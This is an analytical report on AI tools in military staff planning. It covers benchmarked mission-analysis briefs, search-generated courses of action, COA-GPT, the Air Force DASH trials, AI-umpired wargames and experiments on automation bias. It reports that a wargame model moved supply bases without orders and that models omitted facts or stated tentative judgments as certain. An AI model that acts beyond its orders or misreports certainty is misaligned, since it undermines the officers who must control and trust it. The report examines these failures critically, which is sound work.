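In a crisis called Gulf Guardian, a US force has to protect civilians in Cuba without a United Nations mandate. A table in the packet lists seven partner governments and what each offers. The United Kingdom has a patrol in the Caribbean. Jamaica, the Dominican Republic, Colombia and Mexico offer patrols and coordination but are wary that migrants will move on to their countries. Trinidad and Tobago and the Bahamas will take in Cubans temporarily, under the supervision of the UN refugee agency.

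Claude Opus 5's first brief referred to the governments only as "willing regional partners". It cited the right paragraph three times but never named the governments, and its section on known facts left them out. The grader failed the brief on that requirement, so it lost five points.

Nothing in the phrase is false, and an officer who checked the citation would have found a real paragraph on the right subject. But a staff working from the brief would not know which embassies to call, or that four of the governments shared a worry. Another of the model's three briefs on the same crisis named all seven governments, so the word limit did not cause the omission. Running a model several times and comparing the drafts is therefore an easy way to find some omissions, although all the drafts may miss the same thing.

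### From report to fact

Leaving out the word "probably" saves space and makes a sentence read better. The platoon in the earlier example heard engines north of the bridge and called them "probably tracked". This might become "tracked vehicles north of the bridge" in an intelligence summary, and "enemy armour north of the bridge" in the brief. Each change is plausible, but the brief might persuade a commander to move anti-tank weapons there when the platoon's report would not.

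MA-Bench counts it as a wrong move when a brief states a tentative judgment as fact. In one crisis, the intelligence summary blames an Iranian proxy with only moderate confidence, and a brief that presents the blame as certain loses nine points. The models made about four wrong moves of all kinds per brief, about two of them critical. They made the flagged mistake about 27% of the time overall and 44% of the time in the section on known facts. These figures are rougher than the others because the human planners and the grader agreed less often about wrong moves.

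In *Possible or Definite?*, Du, Lu and Qu (2026) had three smaller models from 2025 summarise or rewrite 1,200 clinical documents containing phrases such as "possible pneumonia". The models dropped between 45% and 67% of the findings. They preserved the original degree of certainty in fewer than half of the findings they kept, and turned about two in five of these into definite statements. Instructing the models to preserve uncertainty helped, but the best result was still only 63% preserved.

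The exact rates are uncertain because software identified the findings, with about 82% accuracy in a check by two reviewers, and counted firm denials as well as doubts. Current models may do better. The weakness does not seem to come from misunderstanding the words. When Du and colleagues asked one of the models directly how certain a phrase was, it chose the right one of five levels 78% of the time. A staff might therefore get better results by asking for a separate list of every doubtful statement in the packet and comparing it with the brief, though Du and colleagues did not test this.

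### More words and more reasoning

Removing the 3,000-word limit eliminated some of the omissions in MA-Bench. Of the 20 models, 18 scored higher, and the average gain was about 0.10. Claude Opus 5 rose from third place to first, with a score of 0.699. GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 0.485 to 0.562, but its briefs grew from about 2,300 words to 7,100. At 240 words a minute, reading one takes about half an hour instead of ten minutes.

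A staff could have the model write a long and a short version of the brief and give the commander the short one. An officer can compare the two to find what the model left out of the short version and decide whether the commander should see it.

The limit also cut the ends off many briefs, and the sections on decision points and resources come late in the list of instructions. But the results on decisions were weak even in the 285 briefs that never reached the limit, where the models met 36% of the requirements on decision points and 28% of those on information needs.

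Raising the reasoning effort made little difference. When the researchers ran five models at low, medium and high effort, no model's score changed by more than 0.08. Claude Sonnet 5 improved with effort. GPT-6 Astra generated about 150 times as much reasoning at high effort as at low, but scored slightly worse than it did at medium. A staff short of time will probably gain more from a second draft or a longer one than from a higher effort setting.

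### What a score of 62% can't settle

MA-Bench has no briefs written by people. A planning team would need a week or more to write one, and the researchers spent the experts' time on the requirements instead. A good human staff might score 90% or 60% under the same word limit, so the results don't show whether the models are better or worse than the officers they would assist. The packets are also synthetic, because real ones are too sensitive to use. A real packet might contain map overlays, half-finished slides and three versions of the same annex.

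Three of the four researchers work at Scale AI, which makes Donovan and so has an interest in the subject. Scale AI's *Agentic Warfare* (2026), a paper promoting the military use of AI agents, names Alexandr Wang as the company's founder. Wang now leads AI at Meta, whose model came first. Two things count against a biased result. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro also put Meta's model first when it regraded the briefs, and the researchers have released the packets, requirements, briefs and verdicts for others to check.

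The closest comparison with human work comes from the US Army's staff college. *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) reports that 14 students took about five hours to do a mission analysis by hand, while two students using a set of AI agents took two hours. It rates the AI brief 60% equivalent to the human one, or 90% without the slides that depended on graphics. The agents could describe a map in words but could not draw it.

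The AI brief also lacked risk assessments, which the authors attributed to gaps in their instructions. The agent that assembled the final brief received only the other agents' summaries, not the original orders, so it could not restore anything they had dropped. This was a single trial, and the percentages measure similarity to the students' work. Anything the software found that the students had missed would have made the AI brief look less equivalent.

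A model that sounds capable can also write incomplete briefs. Boyce, Nagl and Wheaton (2026) report in *Can AI Pass the US Army War College?* that four commercial models passed the college's oral examination in early 2026, and that Claude Opus 4.6 averaged an A. Its successor, Claude Opus 5, included only 53% of what MA-Bench's experts wanted in a brief. An oral examiner who notices a gap can ask about it, but a brief must already contain the answer.

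### Figures that were never in the packet

Sometimes a model leaves out a figure because the figure wasn't in the material it was given. Kumar (2026), in *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded*, compared 261 machine-written situation reports on five disasters with 121 from humanitarian organisations. The models worked from social media posts. For Cyclone Idai (2019), the best machine reports covered 15 expected topics about as fully as the professional ones. But across the three main disasters, the machine reports contained only 5 to 11% of the official figures published on the same day.

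Most of those figures were not in the posts, so a better model could not have found them. The figures in the machine reports usually came from the posts, so they can be traced, but they may still be wrong. The machine reports also gave their date and issuing organisation less reliably than the professional ones. Kumar advises checkers to look at figures, dates and sources instead of headings. A military staff has better sources than social media, but its model will have the same problem if the ammunition count in the packet is a day old or missing.

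### A checking order

The officer should check for omissions first, ideally before reading the brief, because a fluent page makes it harder to think of what is missing. The officer can list the tasks, limits, deadlines, units and partners from the original order, then tick off each one that appears in the brief. Tables and annexes need particular attention because the seven governments appeared there.

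The packet itself may have a gap. Wilcox and Metcalf describe an exercise about a Chinese cyber-attack in which the scenario did not mention Taiwan, and neither did Donovan's output or the students. A member of staff noticed the omission.

The next check is for hardening, where the brief states something more firmly than the packet does. Searching the packet for words such as "possible", "unconfirmed" and "assessed" produces a list of doubtful statements to look up in the brief. The best place to start is the brief's section on known facts.

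The officer checks the figures next. Each one needs a source, a time and, if someone calculated it, the calculation. The officer has to open the source, because a statement can have a correct citation and still be incomplete. The Louisiana officers recommend naming a person to check each type of product, and that person should know the subject. Chapa and Cantu (2025), in *Human-Machine Planning*, found that students at the Marine Corps staff college were readiest to use a language model outside their own field. An artillery officer working as a logistics planner was keener to use it, but would also be less likely to notice a missing fuel estimate.

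The officer should check the decisions ahead last, because they depend on the facts. They deserve the most time, since the models handled them worst. For each decision, the brief should give a deadline and the information that would settle it. In the earlier example, it might read: "Within 70 minutes of the start of the attack, decide whether to call the reserve. Find out by then whether the enemy has committed its second company." If the draft only recommends keeping the reserve under review, the officer should work out the deadline and add it.

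## Judging machine-generated courses of action

Some software recommends what the commander should do, in addition to summarizing the situation. It may find a plan by simulating thousands of candidates, or use a language model to write one from the mission and the staff's documents. Either way, the top-ranked plan is only the best of those the software tried, according to a scoring rule that a person wrote. An officer who has to brief the plan should know which alternatives it was compared with and how the scoring rule works.

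### Searching for a plan

Schubert and colleagues use a search in the FOI model. A plan there assigns each Blue platoon to one of the model's 14 boxes. Ten platoons, eight of infantry and two of tanks, can occupy the boxes in about 21 million different ways. Simulating them all would take about 25 days at the program's usual speed, so it tries a small sample and keeps improving it:

1. It starts with 256 placements, which a statistical method spreads evenly over the possibilities.
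2. It simulates each placement against Red's advance and scores the result.
3. It makes new placements from old ones, picking those with better scores more often. About 40% of the time it moves one platoon, more often to a near box than a far one. Otherwise it usually recombines two placements, taking each platoon's box at random from one or the other. Occasionally it makes a mutation instead, sending one platoon to a random box.
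4. It simulates the new placements, adds them to the list and drops the worst, so that 256 remain.
5. It stops when 17 rounds in a row have produced nothing good enough for the top 40.

Recombination helps because one placement may have the delaying platoon in the right box and another the main group, and some of their offspring will have both. With ten platoons, the program simulates about 4,500 placements in seven and a half minutes on twelve processor cores.

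A staff in a hurry can stop the search early and take the best plan found so far. This is riskier with seven platoons, the fewest that can stop Red in this scenario, because winning placements are so rare that the early rounds may not include one. A winning plan may still exist even if the search hasn't found one after two minutes.

Red keeps to its fixed routes, so the search finds the best ambush against an enemy whose movements are known in advance. After each fight that Blue wins, the program also tries up to 40 onward moves for every surviving platoon and continues with the one that turns out best. A real commander would have to choose without knowing how each move would end, so the scores are probably too favourable to Blue.

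The model ignores terrain and weather, so the program also treats a bog as just as good a place to defend as a ridge with a clear view of the road, if their boxes are the same size and the same distance away.

A search can also exploit oddities in the rules. In the model's loss table, defenders in prepared positions destroy 65% of the attackers in one round of a deliberate attack when they have twice the attackers' combat value, but only 30% when they have three times as much. There is no obvious military reason for this, but the search uses the table as it is, and could leave a platoon out of the main fight because adding it would make the score worse. Schubert and colleagues don't report whether this affected their best plan.

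A staff can test for some of these problems by rerunning the five best plans with Red on other roads or half an hour early. The plan that ranked third against the expected route may be the only one that also works against the other routes.

### Fifty-one groups

After thousands of simulations, the top of the list is full of near-copies. A commander who sees ten plans that differ by one platoon has not been given much of a choice. Showing only the winner is no better, Schubert and colleagues argue, because the commander can then only accept or reject it, and may end up ignoring the system. (A single plan may also anchor the staff's thinking.) Their program therefore sorts the plans into groups and shows the best of each. It measures how different two plans are with the formula

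difference = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − s)

where p is the share of platoons that go to different boxes and s is the gap between the two scores, as a share of the whole range of scores. If two plans for seven platoons differ by one platoon and their scores are a tenth of the range apart, the difference is 1 − (6/7 × 0.9), or about 0.23.

With seven platoons, only two of the 51 groups the program formed contained a winning plan. With ten platoons, it formed 44 groups, and more of them contained one. A commander with seven platoons therefore has very little choice of winning plans, which is useful to know before the staff debates the details.

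Including the scores in the formula can put nearly identical plans in separate groups. Suppose moving one platoon turns the best plan into the worst. The two plans look almost the same on the map, but s is 1, so the formula gives the largest possible difference and the program separates them. The commander would want to see them side by side, because they show that the whole plan depends on one platoon arriving in the right place. Schubert and colleagues acknowledge that grouping by placement alone makes this check easier, though they chose to include the scores.

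The display also needs careful reading, because the colour of each group's circle shows the score of its best plan, while the placement shown beside it is the average of all its plans. The top group has 14 plans, with an average of 4.57 infantry platoons in box 12. Its best plan has five there and puts the tank platoon in box 14, but only three of the 14 plans put the tanks in that box, and four put them in box 12. An officer who copied the averages would not reproduce the best plan. The colour also doesn't show whether the other 13 plans win or lose.

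### One enemy platoon for three and a half of ours

The ranking depends on the score. Schubert and colleagues start with the Red combat value left at the end, add 0.2 times Blue's losses and subtract 0.1 times Red's losses. Since both sides always start with the same strength, this simplifies to

score = 1.1 × Red remaining − 0.2 × Blue remaining

and lower is better. In this invented example, Blue starts with a combat value of 0.45:

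| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Red that gets through | None | 0.041 (one fresh BMP-3 platoon) |
| Blue remaining | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| Score with a weight of 0.2 on Blue | −0.030 | −0.035 |
| Score with a weight of 0.1 on Blue | −0.015 | +0.005 |

The program would recommend plan B, which lets a Red platoon through but saves most of the Blue battalion. Halving the weight on Blue would change the recommendation to plan A, which stops every Red platoon but loses two-thirds of Blue's strength. The ranking changes at a weight of about 0.18, so a small adjustment is enough to reverse it.

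With the original weights, keeping out one fresh BMP-3 platoon is worth about 3.6 Bradley platoons. A commander might accept that if the battalion has to fight again tomorrow, but not if the enemy platoon could reach a bridge that the whole division needs. Simulation can't settle whether the trade is right, because that depends on the mission's purpose. Schubert and colleagues give no reason for choosing 0.2 and 0.1.

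They do list their priorities in order, with preventing breakthroughs first and limiting Blue's losses second. Under a strict order of priority, plan A would always win. But in a weighted sum, a large enough gain on the second priority can outweigh a loss on the first.

Schubert and colleagues also use this score to define victory. They count any score below zero as Blue halting Red, but plan B scores −0.035 with a fresh enemy platoon still driving inland. By this rule, Blue can win as long as the Red force that gets through is worth less than 18% of Blue's remaining force. A display should therefore show the number of enemy platoons that got through separately from the score. It could also show the weight at which the top two plans change places, so the commander can see when the ranking is close.

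### COA-GPT

A language model can produce a plan without a list of boxes or thousands of simulations. Goecks and Waytowich (2024), in *COA-GPT*, tested this at the US Army Research Laboratory with GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2023. In the test mission, set in a modified version of the strategy video game StarCraft II, 16 friendly units had to cross a river by any of four bridges, destroy 17 enemy units and seize an objective on the far side.

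The researchers gave the model the mission, the bridges' coordinates, short extracts from doctrine, and the type and exact position of every unit on both sides. A staff never has such complete information about the enemy. The model produced a name for the plan, a short explanation and one command for each unit, which was to move to a point and fight anything on the way or to attack a particular enemy. A person could then ask for changes in ordinary language. Once the game began, the units followed their commands until the end.

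Each version of COA-GPT wrote five plans, and the researchers ran each plan ten times in a game with little randomness, so the 50 runs are not much more informative than five. Working from text alone, COA-GPT scored higher on average than earlier programs that learned by trial and error. It took seconds, while one of those programs had needed 112,000 simulated battles. After human feedback, its best version scored 3.4% lower on average than a human expert who had played the mission 15 times.

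The comparison with the expert both understates and overstates COA-GPT's performance. The expert could redirect units throughout the battle, while COA-GPT gave its orders once, so coming within 3.4% was a good result. But the feedback it received supplied much of its plan. One message told the model to send both aviation units against the enemy's aviation. Another told it to send only the scout to one of the bridges and to split most of the remaining force into two groups to attack the enemy's artillery. The enemy also followed a script, with most of its units waiting at the crossings.

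The scoring rule gave 10 points for each unit that crossed a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed. It subtracted 10 for each friendly unit lost and each retreat back over a bridge. A unit that crossed, destroyed one enemy unit and was then destroyed would earn a net 10 points. None of the listed points were for seizing the objective, which was the mission. COA-GPT's plans lost more friendly units than the other methods did, and the human expert lost the fewest, which a commander would want to know before hearing about the 3.4%.

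In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, Italian Army major Gallitelli (2025) uses COA-GPT as a case study to warn against relying too heavily on measures such as the number of units destroyed. Gallitelli cites the Vietnam War, when American units exaggerated the number of enemy dead to please their superiors. A video game's count would not be inflated this way, but even an accurate count of destroyed units is a poor guide to whether a force has taken its objective, just as an accurate body count would have been a poor guide to whether the Viet Cong would keep fighting.

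Language models have improved greatly since 2023, so COA-GPT's scores are weak evidence of what a current model could do. Public evidence about complete planning systems has grown more slowly. Park, Shim and Kim (2026), who propose a design for such a system in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, report that secrecy still limits what is known about how these systems work and how well they perform.

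### The Air Force's planning sprints

The US Air Force has published some results from DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), a series of two-week trials in Las Vegas. Six company teams and one military team built planning tools for DASH 2 and again for DASH 3, and serving officers and enlisted personnel worked through simulated problems. SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’* describes the tasks in the three 2025 trials. Elizabeth Frost, an Air Force research psychologist, gave the DASH 1 result in Dayton Daily News' *Air Force advances AI tools*.

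| Trial | Task for the software | Headline result |
|---|---|---|
| DASH 1 | Decide what could and should be done about something on the battlefield | Average decision time fell sevenfold |
| DASH 2 | Choose the best weapon for an identified target | Recommendations in under ten seconds, about as accurate as people's |
| DASH 3 | Build a whole plan around the chosen weapon | 97% of the best tool's plans viable, against 48% of people's |

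The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* reports that in DASH 2 the machines generated 30 times as many options as teams of people. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. That is about 300 per problem, far more than anyone could read, so which ones a commander saw would have depended on how they were ranked. Collins (2026), in *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management*, reports that the tools ranked their recommendations by the situation and the commander's intent.

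Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force officer on the team that led the trials, gave more modest numbers in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. The software produced ten plans in roughly eight seconds, while the human operators produced three in 16 minutes. He added that the software's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". A tool might, for example, choose a weapon with an infrared sensor for a target under cloud. The headline calls such errors hallucinations, but in this example the software left out the weather rather than inventing anything. The plan would look sound to anyone who also overlooked the weather.

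The Department of War also mentions a case in which 70% of a tool's recommendations were valid, and estimates that one adjustment to the algorithm would have raised this to over 90%. This is encouraging, since a single fault that causes many errors is easier to fix than many separate ones. But a single fault, such as ignoring cloud, can also spoil hundreds of options at once, so having many options does not protect against it.

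### 97% against 48%

DASH 3, held in September 2025, came closest to the work of a planning staff. Its problems included planning an air strike, moving aircraft whose home base had been damaged, investigating an unusual electromagnetic signal and protecting a disabled Navy ship. According to Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an official Air Force account, participants from the American, British and Canadian forces typically took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, and 48% of these were viable and tactically valid. The software took less than a minute, and 97% of the best tool's plans met the same standard.

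In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*, Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the trials, explained the gap. The organisers deliberately chose unfamiliar problems and put the operators under stress. Both people and software started from about 20 pages of briefing, including spreadsheets of missiles and jammers, and the people often forgot or misremembered the details. Most of them had trained for air operations, and one had only two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The company with the 97% score had converted every spreadsheet and all the written guidance into a form its software could use.

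So the trial partly compared a well-prepared database with tired people's memories. The result is still useful, because real staffs also face unfamiliar problems under stress, and forgetting a missile's range can ruin a plan. But it doesn't show how well people would do with a good look-up tool and their usual systems.

Neither account answers the questions that matter most for a staff thinking of relying on such a tool.

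Breaking Defense attributes the evaluation of the plans to the Air Force, but neither account names the judges, gives their criteria or mentions whether they knew which plans came from software. Judges who know can rate a machine's plans more harshly or more generously. A viable plan, with enough fuel and the right weapon, can also be a poor choice compared with other plans.

Neither account gives the number of plans judged. The 97% is the score of the best of several tools, so it is likely to overestimate how well that tool would do next time. Suppose seven tools were equally good, with 85% of their plans viable in the long run, and judges checked 30 plans from each. The top score would average about 93% by luck alone. Luck can't explain the whole gap between the best tool and the people, though. If all seven tools were only as good as the people, at 48%, the top score would average only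 about 60%. The best tool was therefore very probably better than the people at this test.

Although the trials are named after human-machine teaming, the Air Force has published no separate viability score for people and software working together on DASH 3. Frost predicts that such teams will outperform either alone. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a participant, described some of the outputs as "about 80% solutions" that gave the operators something to build on. A staff would therefore need to know how long it takes to check and repair a machine's plan. If that takes ten minutes, the whole job takes 11 minutes instead of one, which is still less than 19.

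Even if the true rate of workable plans is 97%, the plans still need checking. If a tool offers ten plans and their faults are independent, the chance that at least one is unworkable is about 26%.

Henley reports that the organisers saw no hallucinations in DASH 3, and that people added the weather by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. The software had made mistakes involving weather in DASH 2. Without the scoring criteria, readers cannot tell whether a plan that ignored cloud would have passed.

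The Air Force also meant to measure how many opportunities for a decision were recognised or missed, which is harder. Its call to companies, which BidNet Direct reposted, listed this among the trial's core questions. Henley's account doesn't include an answer, which would be valuable because decision points were among the weakest parts of the briefs in MA-Bench.

Ohlund cautioned that none of the tools was ready for operational use and that generating courses of action was one of 13 steps towards a plan that units could carry out. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* describes a May 2026 trial that chained the three tasks from 2025, using software from different companies. One officer said that the team could complete five or six taskings in the time it had needed for one, though analysis of the trial was still under way. Chaining also makes accuracy more important.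 If each of three steps is right 90% of the time and no later step catches an earlier mistake, the final plan is right only 73% of the time.

The next sprint had a better design. Henley reports in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that the crews did some runs without the companies' tools and some with them. The account includes no viability figures, so people still quote the 97% and 48% from 2025.

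### Nine turns at Fort Leavenworth

Software can also help with the wargame by acting as the umpire. Small Wars Journal's *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College*, published in January 2026, describes a trial on 12 November 2025. Thirty-two officers in two groups spent three days planning a campaign in the Indo-Pacific, then tested their plans with a language model on Vantage, the Army's data platform. Instructors and students of the college, including the people who built the tool, wrote the article.

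For each turn, the officers entered every unit's location, task and purpose in a spreadsheet. The model returned 800 to 1,200 words on what happened, with tables of losses, new positions, supplies and intelligence. The officers then conferred, corrected the result and began the next turn. A turn took 15 to 25 minutes. The two groups completed nine turns in under three hours, while other groups at the college, working by hand, completed one or two.

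Hauck (2026), in *US Army Command and General Staff College leads AI integration*, calls this a fivefold increase. But the nine turns appear to be the total for both groups. If so, each group completed four or five, between two and five times as many as a group working by hand. That would still be a considerable gain, since a plan may fail in one of the extra turns.

The article makes the larger claim that the nine turns were worth 900 because the model ran hundreds of random trials within each one. But repeating a turn a hundred times shows how much luck could change that turn, not what the enemy would do next. The article also lists the system's components as a language model, a map grid, a spreadsheet, prepared prompts and a shared drive, with no separate simulation program. The model had tables of missile hit probabilities to work from, but it could have written "25% average losses, standard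 deviation 5%" without running any trials, so an officer should ask to see them.

The officers had to correct the model repeatedly, in many cases because it was too optimistic about losses or underestimated how many missiles the enemy would fire at once. These errors suggest that an uncorrected wargame would have made the plans look safer than they were. Earlier versions of the exercise had shown what the paper calls an "unacceptable Blue bias". The officers also had to stop the model from moving supply bases without orders, and to brief it again when the exchange exceeded the amount of text it could handle.

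Each group's discussion of a result lasted 60 to 90 seconds. At 240 words a minute, a person can read at most 360 words in that time, less than half of the shortest result. The officers may have divided the text among them or read it beforehand. If they didn't, they probably caught the errors that were obvious at a glance but missed some less obvious ones.

In the sixth turn, the model also identified a critical fuel shortage at a staging base that the supply planners had missed. This is the best evidence in the article that the tool improved a plan, because a fuel shortage can be checked by arithmetic. The article also claims that groups with AI identified 40% more risks and alternative plans, but it doesn't explain how they were counted, and a group that plays more turns will come across more risks.

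### When the umpire seems too generous

Another of the college's wargames shows how hard it is to judge such results. In the game, described in Small Wars Journal's *Accelerating Decision-Making* (2026), officers first gave the model a detailed list of every friendly action, and the results consistently favoured their own side. When they shortened the prompt to the main effort and key tasks, they found the results much more realistic. One likely reason is that the long prompt described the friendly plan in detail and the enemy's hardly at all, though the officers' explanation is that too much detail constrained the model's reasoning.

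In one turn, a friendly battalion of three companies had to pin down more than five enemy companies. The model left the battalion with 75% of its strength and the enemy with 40%. The officers thought this was too optimistic and asked for the reasoning. The model's explanation was that air strikes and artillery were fully available and had suppressed the enemy. The officers had assumed, without saying so, that this support would have little effect. They ran the turn again with weaker support:

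| Artillery | Air support | Battalion's remaining strength |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | Effective | 75% |
| Effective | Marginal | 70% |
| Marginal | Effective | 65% |
| Marginal | Marginal | 55% |

This was a good use of the tool because the staff discovered an assumption about air support that it didn't know it had made, and learned that 20 points of the battalion's strength might depend on it. The commander can now ask how certain that support is.

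The test showed that the model's answers moved in a sensible direction when the inputs changed. Small Wars Journal concludes that it also proved the model's original logic sound, but a model that made every battalion 20 points too strong would have passed too. The episode weakens the earlier finding about prompts as well, because the officers had judged those results by the same sense of realism that misled them here.

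The article doesn't mention repeating any of the four versions. Before comparing them, the staff should run the unchanged turn several times. If the battalion's remaining strength varies between 65% and 80% across those runs, the five-point difference between weaker and full air support may be chance, and the staff shouldn't move aircraft because of it.

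## How staffs over-trust, misread or ignore the machine

The officers at Fort Leavenworth who doubted the battalion's 75% figure asked the model for its reasoning and found in it an assumption they had made themselves. If they had been more rushed, they might have accepted the figure without asking, which would have been automation bias. They might also have dismissed the tool. Researchers call that algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice despite evidence that it is better than one's own judgement. Staffs make other mistakes that look similar but need different remedies, and experiments have tested some of these mistakes far more than others.

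### Five mistakes

In this invented example, a battalion is holding a bridge with the help of a machine-made summary:

| Mistake | Example | What it looks like in the staff |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting a wrong output | The summary puts the reserve 90 minutes away, which covers only the drive, and the staff plans on 90 | Nobody opens the source, and an objection ends when someone points at the screen |
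| Missing what the tool did not flag | No fuel warning appears, so nobody checks the fuel | The discussion covers only the items on the display |
| Anchoring on the first answer | The tool's first plan defends from the east bank, and so does every later version | Officers repair the plan when they should replace it |
| Misreading a correct figure | "90% confidence" that the vehicles are tanks becomes a 90% chance that the plan will work | The figure changes its meaning between the display and the briefing |
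| Rejecting good advice | The tool warns that the bridge is too weak for tanks, but it was wrong about something else yesterday | Officers demand more proof from the tool than from a captain with the same information |

An article from the Modern War Institute warns military leaders about two kinds of error. Researchers call acting on a machine's wrong advice an error of commission, and failing to act because the machine gave no warning or recommendation an error of omission. War on the Rocks (2026) describes a related danger in targeting. In ordinary automation bias, a commander sees several plausible targets and gives too much weight to the recommended one. But where an organisation values speed above deliberation, its software can narrow the options before the commander knows that anyone has made a choice. Telling the commander to be sceptical then does little good, because the missing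 option has to come from outside the tool.

Officers can anchor on an estimate even when they distrust it. Suppose an officer doubts the 90-minute estimate and adds 20 minutes for loading. The new estimate of 110 minutes feels cautious, but the earlier timeline, which included every step, came to 200.

Misreading a correct answer is an old problem. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) retells Herodotus' story of King Croesus, who asked an oracle whether to attack Persia and heard that he would destroy a great empire. He took this to mean Persia, attacked, and destroyed his own empire.

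A confidence score invites the same mistake. Suppose software is 90% confident that the enemy's reserve is at a crossroads. The staff's plan has a 60% chance of working if the reserve is there and a 20% chance if it is somewhere else. The plan's overall chance of success is then

0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.56

or 56%, and an officer who briefs "90%" has turned a slightly better than even chance into a near certainty. The score for a single sighting can mislead as well. If a detector recognises 90% of tanks but also mistakes 10% of trucks for tanks, and a column has 10 tanks and 90 trucks, it will label nine tanks and nine trucks as tanks. Only half of its "tanks" are real.

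Some companies and officials have proposed software that would estimate a plan's chance of success. Probasco and colleagues advise extra scrutiny of such forecasts, because few tactical models that go beyond physics have ever been adequately validated. They also point out that some uncertainty will always remain, just as knowing from a thousand tosses that a coin is fair doesn't let anyone predict the next toss.

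The experiments below deal mainly with accepting wrong advice and rejecting good advice. None of them measured how often officers misread a confidence score.

### "The machine said it was okay"

A planning team made two of these mistakes in a game at the US Army War College on 18 July 2025. Wilcox and Metcalf report that the players, who were on a course for theatre army staffs, used the AI tool Donovan in a scenario for US Army Pacific. After an earlier game, the organisers discouraged the team from using the tool at the outset. The players asked Donovan for a solution as soon as the rules allowed, still early in the game. Its plan looked valid but did not account for resource limits. Thirty minutes into play, the team realised that the plan was flawed, but one member still deferred to it, saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf think the team nearly lost the game because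 of it.

Wilcox and Metcalf attribute the lost half hour to anchoring. That is plausible, but teams also take time to find flaws in plans they wrote themselves, and the article gives no comparable time for a team without Donovan. The player's remark is better evidence of automation bias than the delay, because the player made it after the flaw had come to light. But it came from only one player, and the team did find the flaw. Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal.

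In their other example, a cyber-attack exercise held on 1 July, the students ended with a policy proposal far less aggressive than Donovan's first recommendation, so they did not simply stick to it. But they never mentioned Taiwan, which Donovan had also left out.

### What civilians did with a machine's advice

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment, which tested 9,000 civilian adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then saw a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and randomly varied whether its advice was right.

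Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. Random advice contradicts about half of all first answers, so they may have switched to the advised answer in as many as 46% of the disagreements.

This measures reliance, which is not always a mistake. In the practice rounds, participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five, or 53%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. A person who is nearly guessing has good reason to follow an extensively tested adviser. Participants who did well in practice relied on the AI less. Those with a perfect score changed their answers about 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those with no correct answers.

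Horowitz and Kahn were mainly interested in what people already knew about AI, which they measured with an index of knowledge, familiarity and experience. They estimated that people at the bottom of the index would switch to an AI's answer 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with some background and 16% for those with the most. They suggest that a little knowledge makes people overconfident and that more knowledge corrects this. The differences are modest, and they are between different people, so they do not show how a course on AI would affect an individual officer.

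Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) found much stronger deference in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. They tested 135 people in a laboratory and 423 online in a simulated drone mission. In each trial, participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, marked with the symbol of an enemy or an ally. One image then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said from memory whether it had been marked as enemy or ally, heard a robot's opinion, answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot disagreed with them half the time, at random.

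| | Laboratory | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Correct on the first answer | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Correct on the final answer when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

Participants changed their answers in most disagreements with the robot, even though it had introduced itself as fallible and they had already committed to an answer. Using a plainer machine made little difference. Online, people gave way in 67.9% of disagreements with a talking, gesturing humanoid and in 65.1% with a device that displayed its answer in a text box.

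In one experiment, people who kept their answer after a robot agreed with it became about 16 percentage points more confident, although the agreement was random. A staff can make the same mistake if it treats a tool's agreement as confirmation when the staff and the tool relied on the same report.

Holbrook and colleagues made the task hard to remember and gave no feedback, so their participants had little else to rely on. Those who gave way had felt less sure to begin with. A staff officer can usually telephone a unit or check another source, but one who is tired, unsure and cut off from the unit is in much the same position.

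### Cadets, officers and Israeli soldiers

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the aircraft task in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier experiment who were no older than 25 and had attended university. These figures come from the easier rounds with AI advice, apart from the practice scores:

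| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of all these rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of rounds with wrong advice (adjusted estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as rejecting correct advice, as a share of all these rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the civilians. They were better at the task, which gave them more reason to trust themselves, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested as when it was described as still in testing, while the civilians hardly distinguished between the two.

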